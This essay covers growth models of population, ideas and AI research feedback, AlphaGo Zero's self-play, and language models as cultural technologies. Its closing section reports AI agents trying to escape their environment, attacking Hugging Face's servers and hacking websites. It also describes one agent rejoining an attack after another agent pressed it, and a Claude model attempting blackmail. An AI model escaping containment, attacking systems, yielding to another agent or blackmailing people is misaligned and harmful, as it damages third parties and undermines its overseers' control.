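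Output must have grown faster too, since most people lived near subsistence and a larger population had to produce more food. Growth in income per person sped up later, from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century.

Kremer argues that more people have more ideas, and that better ideas let the same land support more people. In his model, nobody becomes cleverer and no single invention matters more than the rest. If he is right, a growing number of people contributing ideas made the population grow more than two thousand times as fast without any jump.

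### Kremer's model

Let *N* be the number of people and *A* the level of technology, meaning how much a given number of people can produce on a given amount of land.

1. Each person has the same chance of a useful idea, however many other people there are. An idea costs no more to invent if a billion people use it than if ten do, so everybody benefits from everybody's ideas. The growth rate of *A* is therefore *gN*, where *g* is the average person's contribution.
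2. There is only so much land, so each extra person adds less output than the one before. If a third of output goes to landowners, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, income per person is proportional to *A*/*N*^(1/3).
3. When income rises above subsistence, the population grows until income is back where it was. *N* is therefore proportional to *A*³, and a doubling of technology eventually supports eight times as many people.
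4. The population then grows three times as fast as technology, at a rate of 3*gN*.

So the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size. Suppose that 10 million people take 1,000 years to double. Twenty million people grow at twice the rate, so the next doubling takes 500 years, and later ones take 250, 125 and so on. The total time stays below 2,000 years, however many doublings we add. After ten doublings, 1,998 years have passed and there are ten billion people, who would need less than a year to double again. Under ordinary exponential growth, the same ten doublings would take 10,000 years.

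In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population estimates. They calculated, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the population was still finite, and it remained so after the date passed.

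Population size matters far more in this model than in Henrich's model of toolkits, where each doubling of the population adds the same fixed amount to the rate of improvement. Suppose the first doubling again takes 1,000 years, but each doubling raises the growth rate only by its original amount. Growth is then two, three and four times as fast as at the start, so the next three doublings take 500, 333 and 250 years. The first ten doublings take about 2,930 years in total, and the tenth takes 100 years instead of two. Growth still speeds up, but the total time keeps growing without limit as the doublings continue, so the population never becomes infinite.

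The population estimates fit Kremer's version better. Each doubling of the population raised its annual growth rate by about 0.01 percentage points between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and by about 0.45 points between the year 1 and 1950. If population size had only a logarithmic effect on growth, the two figures should be similar.

Both models may still be right, since Henrich's describes a single skill while Kremer's covers inventions of every kind, and a larger population can work on more kinds of invention. A million AI systems that all try to improve the same algorithm may therefore add much less than a million working across all of science and engineering.

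### Two tests

Kremer compared population with population growth over 37 periods, from a million years ago to the 1980s. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as expected if ideas come only from people. For the 1800 population of 900 million, the line gives growth of 0.47% a year, compared with an actual rate of 0.58% over the next fifty years.

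The obvious weakness is that the Stone Age population figures are rough estimates. Kremer's main source puts the population in 4000 BC at 7 million, and another that he uses puts it at 86.5 million. He repeated the analysis with three other sets of estimates and found the same relationship, with a slope between 0.50 and 0.82. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the last few centuries, when growth was fastest, largely determine the slope.

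Random errors would tend to hide the relationship, though. If the population estimate for one year is too low, growth after that year looks too fast, which makes small populations seem to grow quickly. Early growth rates must also have been tiny, whatever the exact figures. If 4 million people in 10,000 BC had increased by even 0.1% a year, there would have been nearly 90 billion by the year 1.

A harder problem is that technology also allows populations to grow, so anything that sped up technology would have produced much the same graph. Perhaps each invention makes the next one easier, and the number of people is irrelevant. Kremer answers that for this to match the historical record, a doubling of technology would have to make technology grow eight times as fast. But technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and its growth rate stayed the same or fell.

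Kremer's other test compares places that could not share ideas. At the end of the Ice Age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off nearly all contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions all began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors from the start. The table shows the regions around 1500, just after Columbus reconnected the Old World and the Americas.

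| Region | Land (million km²) | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, as did Tasmanians, who had fewer tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If every order were equally likely, the four regions that stayed inhabited would fall in this order 1 time in 24, and all five would do so 1 time in 120. The dispute over which tools the Tasmanians lost hardly affects this calculation, which uses only the regions'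 ranks.

Five cases are too few to rule out other explanations. A larger landmass is also likely to have more plants and animals worth domesticating, and more than half of Australia is inhospitable desert. The model also fits the numbers only roughly. When Kremer set the average person's contribution to match the Old World, the model gave the Americas only about a sixth of their actual population density. That contribution was also about six times as high as the one that fits the world population data. Kremer thinks poor estimates of ancient populations explain part of the mismatch, but allows that his equation may be too simple. The test is good evidence that isolation and small populations slow technological progress, but weak evidence that the rate of progress is exactly proportional to population.

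### One curve or several

Even in Kremer's figures, growth did not rise steadily. The population grew by about 0.12% a year in the last thousand years BC, but by only 0.04% a year in the next thousand. Hanson has argued that long-term growth is better described as a sequence of exponential modes, in which the growth rate stayed roughly constant for a very long time and then became much faster, first with farming and later with industry.

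Kremer's statistics don't settle whether the pattern of growth changed sharply around 1800. He found no clear break at that date in the full data, but did find one when he left out the years after 1960. He attributes some slow periods to disasters such as the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and accepts that something about the industrial era may have made each inventor more productive. He also objects that theories with sharp breaks treat most of history as stagnation, even though those years produced the wheel, the plough and the compass.

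If a single growth curve describes history, extra AI labour should speed up growth from the start. If growth comes in separate modes, the extra labour might do little until something else changed, and then the economy could move to a much faster growth rate within a few decades. Even then, growth would speed up without requiring a jump in the level of technology. The modes account also has to explain why each mode was faster than the last, and one obvious candidate is a larger population.

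### Why the loop broke

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and had fallen to 1.8% by the 1980s. If growth had kept to Kremer's line, today's population of more than eight billion would be growing by over 4% a year.

Kremer's fuller model explains the change by a limit on how fast people can have children. While technology improved slowly, the population grew fast enough to use up the gains. As the number of inventors rose, technology began to improve faster than the population could grow, so income per person rose. But richer people had fewer children. Kremer mentions several likely reasons, including the higher value of parents' time, especially women's, and the spread of education. Ideas still raised output, but higher output no longer produced more people to have ideas.

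Meanwhile, each researcher was adding less to growth. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of American productivity by the effective number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, the effective number of researchers had risen 23-fold while productivity growth had fallen by somewhat less than half, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

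They found the same trend in particular industries. Chipmakers came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling transistor density every two years. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and by around 10% a year in the average company they studied.

The phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" suggests more than these figures show. Bloom and colleagues count a fixed percentage improvement as one idea. Suppose a researcher adds one unit to output every year. That is a 1% improvement when output is 100 but only 0.5% when output is 200, so measured research productivity halves even though the researcher is as inventive as before. Bloom and colleagues say a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, which is the question that matters for forecasting growth.

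One of them, Charles Jones, had built the pattern into growth theory in the 1990s. In his equation, growth keeps slowing if the number of researchers stays constant, so steady growth requires ever more researchers. This can explain why American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years while research effort multiplied, as Jones describes in *AI and Our Economic Future*. It also implies that growth will slow when the number of researchers grows more slowly.

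### How AI could close the loop again

Richer societies have had fewer children, but they can build more computers. If AI can do research, better technology can once again lead to more researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses Jones's equation to find when this would make growth explosive. A slightly more general version of the reasoning has three steps.

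1. In each period, technology *A* rises by an amount proportional to *L*^*p* × *A*^*q*, where *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *p* is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *q* is low if each discovery makes the next one harder.
2. AI does the research, and better technology provides more AI labour, so that *L* is proportional to *A*^*m*.
3. Technology therefore rises by an amount proportional to *A*^(*pm* + *q*).

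If *pm* + *q* equals 1, growth is exponential. If the sum is more than 1, the growth rate rises as technology improves, and if it is less than 1, the growth rate falls. For example, if the sum is 1.5, the growth rate doubles when technology quadruples.

The same condition applies to the past. Kremer combined the ancient and modern records to estimate a *p* of 1.2 and a *q* of 0.4. In farming societies, population rose with the cube of technology, so *m* was 3. In rich countries, better technology no longer adds people, so *m* is about 0. The table compares these cases with two about AI. Li and colleagues borrow the estimates for AI software for illustration, and those for technology as a whole come from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In both AI cases, the number of computers is fixed and AI labour rises in proportion to technology.

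| Case | *p* | *q* | *m* | *pm* + *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming societies | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Rich societies without AI | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| AI that improves AI software | 1.40 | −0.01 | 1 | 1.39 |
| AI that improves all technology | 0.75 | −1.4 | 1 | −0.65 |

The rows measure technology differently, so each sum shows only whether that case is above or below 1. By these estimates, AI that improves its own software could cause explosive growth in software efficiency. But the result depends on a *p* of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord assumes that *p* is at most 1, because people working at the same time get in each other's way. With a *p* of 1 and the same *q*, the sum is 0.99, just too low for explosive growth. It may not be fair to change one estimate and keep the other, but the example shows how narrow the margin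 is.

The fishing-out problem also applies to AI software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data and finding a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Other easy gains may remain, but these two discoveries can only be made once.

For technology as a whole, better software alone would leave the sum far below 1. The sum would exceed 1 only if *m* were above 3.2, meaning that a doubling of technology brought more than nine times as much AI labour. That is conceivable, because a richer economy could also buy more computers, so AI labour would grow with both the number of machines and how well each one works.

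Even if the condition failed, progress could temporarily speed up enough to transform the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what happens if effective research labour grows fivefold a year for a decade, whatever the reason. Labour grows almost ten-million-fold in that time, but diminishing returns cancel most of the effect, so technology improves about 50-fold. That improvement would otherwise take more than 300 years.

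### Automating research or automating everything

In *The Duplicator*, the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky explains the loop with an imaginary machine that instantly copies people. Suppose 100 people produce 100 units of goods a year and each copy costs 10 units. If they spend everything on copies, their population grows by 10% in a year. Once new ideas double each person's output, the population grows by 20% a year. In the final section of a later post, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky estimates that such a machine could make the economy double every year or even every month, compared with every few decades now.

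In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky applies the idea to AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He calls it PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA may be one system or many working together, so the argument does not require a single superhuman mind.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett object to the emphasis on research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they estimate that formal research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Businesses and governments also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as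 on research labour. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect that an AI that could do any job would contribute most by doing ordinary jobs.

They also doubt that research will be automated first. Of a medical scientist's 14 tasks, they judged that only six require only abstract reasoning. The others involve work such as preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and running studies. By the time AI can do all of that, they argue, it will already have taken over a large share of more routine work. They expect takeoff to be spread across the economy and obvious to everyone, with waves of job losses before any explosion in scientific progress.

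The 20% figure probably understates research's contribution, because the two sources of growth are hard to separate. Companies buy better machines partly because somebody has invented them, and without new inventions, more of the same equipment would add less and less to output. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if research caused all the productivity growth that labour and equipment don't explain, a given percentage increase in research would raise output only half as much as the same increase in labour.

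Their account fits the cultural view of human power fairly well. A mechanic who finds a quicker way to repair an engine, or a manager who copies a good routine from another company, adds to the shared stock of knowledge without appearing in any research budget. Karnofsky's argument is about AI that does the work of scientists, while theirs implies that people make many of their contributions in ordinary work. If so, AI would have to take over much of that work too before a large share of human contributions was automated.

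Economic theory gives them some support. In their review of the field, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, because machines could build more machines. Fully automating research might not do so on its own. With production automated, the economy could again turn its output into more workers, now machines, as it did when rising incomes led people to have more children.

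The newest models are attempts to combine the two. The model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a technological loop, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

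Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, simulate a much slower change. If automation continues its historical pattern, American growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, because the tasks that people still do limit overall growth. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060. Their estimates of how hard it is to find ideas are also more pessimistic, with a *p* of 1 and a *q* of −2. In farming societies with an *m* of 3, these figures would give a sum of exactly 1, which means no acceleration. Growth did accelerate, so either ideas became harder to find more slowly in the past, or population rose by more than the cube of technology.

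Davidson's and Jones's teams agree that automation can speed up further automation and even cause an explosion, but their dates differ by decades. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the wider disagreement to such bottlenecks. One critic, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because he expects automation to come sooner than they assume. Historical data can't settle this, because an average from 1950 onwards mostly reflects machines that could not read, write or program.

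### Physical limits and regulation

Nothing physical can become infinite, and Ord doubts that anybody who uses these models thinks otherwise. He treats the infinite result as a sign that something outside the model must take over first. Even ordinary growth of 2% a year can't continue indefinitely, because it would multiply output by about 10^86 in 10,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But we can infer little from this about how far growth can go before it slows. For example, the population grew many hundredfold after the end of the Ice Age before it stopped following Kremer's curve.

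A delay is enough to rule out infinite growth in a finite time. Each cycle of AI improvement involves designing, training and testing a new system, and perhaps making new chips. If a cycle always takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year, and each can add only a finite amount. Li and colleagues find that any fixed delay also prevents infinite growth in their own model. Growth can still be faster than exponential in both cases, and Ord thinks this is what an explosive process would normally look like. Human population growth had a long delay of this kind, because children take many years to grow up and have ideas. Software takes much less time, so AI improvement could speed up far more before the delay began to matter.

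Governments could also slow things down by limiting the use of AI in medicine or law, or by refusing permits for power stations and data centres. A common reply is that regulation could easily delay AI in the professions, but that this would not matter much because AI that automated AI research could go on to solve the remaining problems. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote this reply at the start of a presentation.

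This works for technical problems, such as building a capable robot, but not for legal requirements, such as building permits. Rules about who may treat patients would slow the growth of output more than the growth of knowledge, while limits on computers or on AI research would slow both. Competition makes strict limits harder to keep, since a country that allows faster growth would soon be richer and better armed than one that doesn't. But falling birth rates broke a feedback loop between population and ideas that had lasted for thousands of years, largely through the choices of people who weren't trying to slow technology.

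## Go programs that learned with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Rulebooks for the modern game date to the year 557, and players have since developed many proverbs, opening theory and standard corner sequences. In 2017, a program that had never seen a human game became stronger than any human player, which makes Go the clearest case against the view that great ability must rest on inherited culture.

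AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned AI company DeepMind, started from human culture. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), DeepMind first trained it to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs and then had it play against itself. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. It still went beyond what it had copied. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose its most famous move, the 37th of the second game.

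In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which had only the rules and began by playing at random.

### How self-play works

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search explores how the game might continue, mostly after moves the network rates highly. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the training as a cycle.

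1. The network starts with random settings.
2. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone.
3. The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
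5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The winner produces the next 25,000 games.

This is a feedback loop. A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the next network better moves to learn from.

The program played 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. This network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that was first trained on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

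The score of 100 to 0 exaggerates what DeepMind gained by leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to its design were each worth about 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Master is a fairer comparison, because it had the same design and learning method but started from human games. It ended up only 327 points behind, so human games were unnecessary but starting from them wasn't a great handicap.

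### Centuries of Go in three days

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its play showed a basic grasp of influence and territory. It found corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. It mastered ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them early.

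One learning system rediscovered and surpassed in a few days the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many centuries. Go is therefore a counterexample to Grace's inference that a mind without accumulated culture would do about as well as a Stone Age genius. It is also a counterexample to Hanson's expectation that an isolated system would fall behind a large community whose members share what they learn.

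AlphaGo Zero still relied on a long series of small improvements, as human players did, but it made them without anyone else's help. Each version started with everything the previous one had learned, with no copying loss, and the 400 test games filtered out changes that didn't help, so the ratchet effect operated within a single machine. Someone who played five games a day for 50 years would play about 91,000 games. The program played 4.9 million, more than 50 times as many.

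The people who built AlphaGo Zero also relied on culture. They took the network's basic design from image recognition and the search method from earlier Go programs. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a machine can do without inherited knowledge of Go, but not that a society without computer science could have built such a machine.

Human players had also done better than the match results suggest. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 and found that programs trained without human games settled on much the same families of openings as people. Beheim takes this as evidence that people solve problems well collectively. The evidence is limited because Beheim classifies openings mainly by their first two moves, and players who make the same first two moves can differ greatly in skill. AlphaGo Zero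 was rated 5,185, while no human has been rated above 3,900.

### Whether it was a jump

DeepMind soon generalised the method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used one algorithm to learn chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AI Impacts has not investigated the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in how well one system could play several games, but asks whether anyone had cared enough about that measure to work on it. If nobody had, a sudden improvement would be less surprising. The group adds that one jump among many areas of AI progress would give little reason to expect a jump in any other particular area. It would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress had included a large jump on a measure people were already trying to improve.

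Strength at Go is such a measure. The table shows DeepMind's ratings for its own programs.

| Program | First major result | Started from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | No | 5,185 |

The step to AlphaGo Zero was the smallest of the three steps. There was a larger one earlier, between Crazy Stone and the first AlphaGo. DeepMind rated Crazy Stone, an older program, at only about 1,900. If there was a jump in Go, it probably came with the first AlphaGo, which learned from human games and ran on 176 graphics processors.

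AlphaGo Zero improved very quickly but gradually. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that each round of training made the program only slightly better. But the rounds were so short that it went from random moves to superhuman play within days.

### Exact rules, free simulation and a clear winner

Three features of Go made this speed possible. The rules are exact, so the program can compute the position that follows any move. Simulating a game takes very little compute. Every game also has a clear winner, so a loss is never scored as a win.

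AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in 72 hours, or about 19 per second. If its games averaged 200 moves, it also simulated about 1.6 trillion continuations. If each continuation had been a one-second laboratory experiment, running them one after another would have taken about 50,000 years.

Outside games, mathematics comes closest to meeting these conditions, since a computer can check a formal proof, although it cannot check whether a theorem is worth proving. Programmers can run thousands of automatic tests on new code, but the tests catch only the kinds of mistakes someone thought to test for. Engineers can simulate an aircraft wing cheaply, but the simulation is approximate, and a program that searches through enough designs may find one that works only because of an error in the simulation. In medicine, education and government, a single result can take years, and people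 may disagree about whether it was a success.

Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would help predict the shapes of proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold later did this far better than people could, but it needed accumulated human knowledge. It learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, because there was no fast and exact simulator to learn from instead.

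### What professionals learned

Strong Go programs became available to the public in 2017, and professionals began to study with them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect using 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, a superhuman program chose the best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. If the program's move gave a 60% chance and the human's gave 57%, the human's move scored 97 out of 100.

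The quality of play had hardly changed in 66 years, but after the programs arrived it rose by about 0.6 points per move. Over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60, that could add roughly 18 percentage points to a player's chance of beating someone who hadn't improved. Moves that took a game into a sequence never seen before improved more, by about 1.1 points. They had been 0.6 points worse than other moves on average, and the gap shrank to about 0.1.

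The 66 years of little improvement fit poorly with the idea that more minds bring faster progress. Beheim's records contain 881 players from 1946 to 1972 and 3,334 from 1992 to 2015, yet the larger community played hardly any better. Players may have copied each other too much, a risk Muthukrishna and Henrich warn about, or been unable to tell which of their ideas were good. The programs addressed the second problem because they could give any move a numerical score.

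*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps rule out causes of improvement other than the new programs, which a comparison of play before and after 2017 can't do. Players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while other players did. Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement. Shin and colleagues also found improvement in moves that differed from the program's choice, and in moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position neither player has seen before.

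Professional play became less varied as it improved. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied corner sequences in nearly 70,000 professional games. One sequence that professionals had almost never played rose to 18.7% of the total after 2017. The combined share of the four most common sequences, which had been 8 to 13% for years, rose to as much as 37%. The strongest players changed the most, perhaps because the programs don't explain the moves they recommend and it takes expertise to see what those moves are for. If the programs are wrong about a corner sequence, professionals are now less likely to find out by trying something else.

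### An experiment with machine teachers

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes three conditions for a machine's discovery to become a lasting part of human culture. The discovery must be hard enough that people would seldom make it themselves. People must also be able to learn it, pass it on, and see that it works better than what they already do.

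The researchers tested this in an experiment with 1,155 people, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. Each player made ten moves through a network of 12 points, and each move raised or lowered their score. Players who avoided losses could get at most 200 points per move, or 2,000 in total. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points at the start to reach moves worth 400 each, for a total of up to 2,650. Nobody saw the same network twice, so players had to learn the strategy rather than memorise a route.

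Thirty groups each had five generations of eight players. Fifteen groups were entirely human. In the other fifteen, three of the first-generation players were machines, which had found the best strategy in about five minutes of trial and error on 1,000 networks. People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, repeated them and then tried for themselves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

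Of the 600 people in the all-human groups, only one discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In every mixed group, at least one person learned it from the machines. Nine of the fifteen mixed groups still had it in the last generation.

People missed the strategy mainly because they avoided losses. Random moves would have led to three losses almost three times as often as people's choices did, and people's bias against losses grew stronger with practice. One player wrote that "picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all". Those who learned the strategy often understood it. About 40% of people in the mixed groups who had learned from an earlier player described taking losses on purpose, compared with 2% in the all-human groups.

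The strategy spread because its advantage was obvious. About 87% of learners chose to learn from the player with the highest score, and in the first generation that could learn from machines, 90% chose a machine. In the researchers' simulations, good strategies died out when they were hard to pass on or when luck made scores unreliable.

The experiment shows that people can adopt and keep a machine's discovery, but not how often this will happen, because the researchers designed the task to meet their own conditions. In pilot studies, people found the simpler strategies without help and couldn't learn the ones that required long, exact sequences of moves. The mixed groups' lead also shrank, from about 405 points per network in the first generation after the machines to 229 in the last. With only eight players in each generation, the strategy could disappear if a few of them copied it poorly.

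AlphaFold's discoveries don't meet the second condition, because biologists use its predictions but haven't learned from it how to predict a protein's shape themselves. The predictions still add to the shared stock of knowledge, but if biologists lost access to the program, they couldn't make new ones. In the experiment, by contrast, nine groups were still using the machines' strategy four generations after the machines had gone.

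## Language models trained on the human written record

A language model is a program that predicts how text will continue. It gets most of its abilities from what people have written, including books, scientific papers, computer code and much of the internet, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go. The AI agents that solved open problems in mathematics in 2026 are built around such models. Language models are therefore a good test of how much a machine can do by inheriting human culture, and of whether it can then add to that culture.

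### How a model inherits the record

Developers usually train a model in three stages.

1. **Prediction.** The model reads some text and gives a probability for each possible next word. Training then adjusts the model to make the actual next word more likely.
2. **Feedback.** People rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely.
3. **Checkable tasks.** The model tries problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming many times, and a computer checks the results. Training reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

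In the first stage, the model's score for each word is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. Suppose that in the training text, "a cup of" is followed by "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities scores −0.61 on average. One that gives "tea" 90% and "coffee" 10% scores −0.76, because it scores much worse whenever the next word is "coffee". The best score comes from matching the frequencies in the training text, whether or not the text is true. This stage therefore teaches the model to reproduce the patterns in that text, as the statistician Shalizi (2025) explains in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*.

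Most questions that people ask a model are new, at least in their wording. Shalizi writes that the model can still give sensible answers because it treats different contexts as similar. Doing so also loses detail, because it ignores some distinctions between those contexts.

Training a model only to predict text does little to push it beyond what people have written. Training it on tasks with checkable answers can, because a correct answer is rewarded even if nobody has ever written it down. If a model finds a proof once in every 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts produce about ten successes to learn from, but if it never succeeds, it learns nothing. What the model has learned from human writing therefore determines which problems it can solve at first, and each success can bring harder ones within reach. The chains of students improved their wheels in much the same way, by trying variations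 and keeping what worked.

### What text leaves out

Shalizi points out that intellectual traditions consist largely of formulas and conventions, many of which even experts have never put into words. People learn them by reading examples and trying to produce their own, and a model can also learn them from examples. So a model can acquire unstated knowledge if that knowledge affects what people write.

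Other skills leave few traces in text. Franklin's expedition carried an extensive library, but the men starved, presumably because their books didn't teach the survival skills that Netsilik hunters practised. Much of the knowledge that people have built into factories is hard to find in documents for the same reason. Firms pass on some of it when beginners work alongside experts. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a model by Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level work can reduce long-term growth by interrupting this process.

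Institutions also hold knowledge that no single document contains. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe how a market price sums up what many buyers and sellers know, and how officials coordinate mostly by adjusting to one another and only a little through central orders. Like people, a model can use a price without having the knowledge behind it, but only if somebody gives it access to the market. Similarly, reading about laboratories doesn't give a model access to one.

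Every summary also loses something. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators then mixed good grain with worse until the mixture barely qualified for a better grade, and farmers felt cheated. Farrell and Shalizi argue that a language model is a summary too. Its training sacrifices accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones, and its output may not show when it has reached a situation it handles badly.

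### A cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to see large models as intelligent agents in the making. They compare the models to writing, print and internet search, which let people use what others have learned, and to markets and bureaucracies, which condense what millions of people know into prices and statistics. Large models do some of both, since they give access to a huge body of text and can reorganise it on request. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

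AI can still be important on this view. Farrell and colleagues think that advances in printing played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, though people still had to write the pamphlets. People can explore a changing world, revise their beliefs and choose new goals, and cultural technologies would be useless without anyone who could do these things. Farrell and colleagues accept that a machine might one day do them too, but they say that scaling, which means giving current designs more data and computing power, won't produce such a machine. They also expect models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in the training data or entirely new.

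Shalizi goes further in the blog post, denying that the models can reason or plan, or that they have goals even in the way a thermostat does. Shalizi thinks worrying that they will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

### The agents of 2026

An AI agent is a language model connected to other programs so that it can give commands, see the results and choose its next step. By autumn 2026, agents had solved major open problems in mathematics and hacked into websites. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to escape from the closed environment they were running in and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

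The prediction about new situations now looks too pessimistic, because models have solved open problems whose solutions were not in the training text, as far as anyone knows. Models may still do worse on new problems than on familiar ones, but they can solve some of them. The claim about scaling is harder to judge because, besides scaling models up, developers trained them on checkable tasks and connected them to tools. Shalizi's denial that models can reason or plan has held up worst. Perhaps "reasoning" could be defined so that a program can find a new proof without it, but then we could infer little about what a program can do from its inability to reason.

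The best defence of the cultural view since these events is Shalizi and Farrell's *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026). It begins with the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living person, and intellect, the stored result that others can use. Barzun's example of intellect is the alphabet, which millions of people can learn although they could never have invented it.

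Shalizi and Farrell then compare language models to the singers of epics whom researchers recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. These singers couldn't read. They rebuilt the poem at each performance from stock characters, phrases and episodes, rather than memorising thousands of lines. A language model has similar building blocks for nearly every subject people have written about. An agent can combine mathematical ideas, run the result through the proof-checking language Lean, and use the outcome to decide what to try next.

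This account explains some strange behaviour. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent apparently paused after realising what it was taking part in, but it rejoined when another agent sent the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Shalizi and Farrell think the message moved it into a different story. Similarly, Anthropic traced an attempt at blackmail by its model Claude to internet text that portrays AI as evil. However, an agent that is acting out a story about hackers can still break into a real server.

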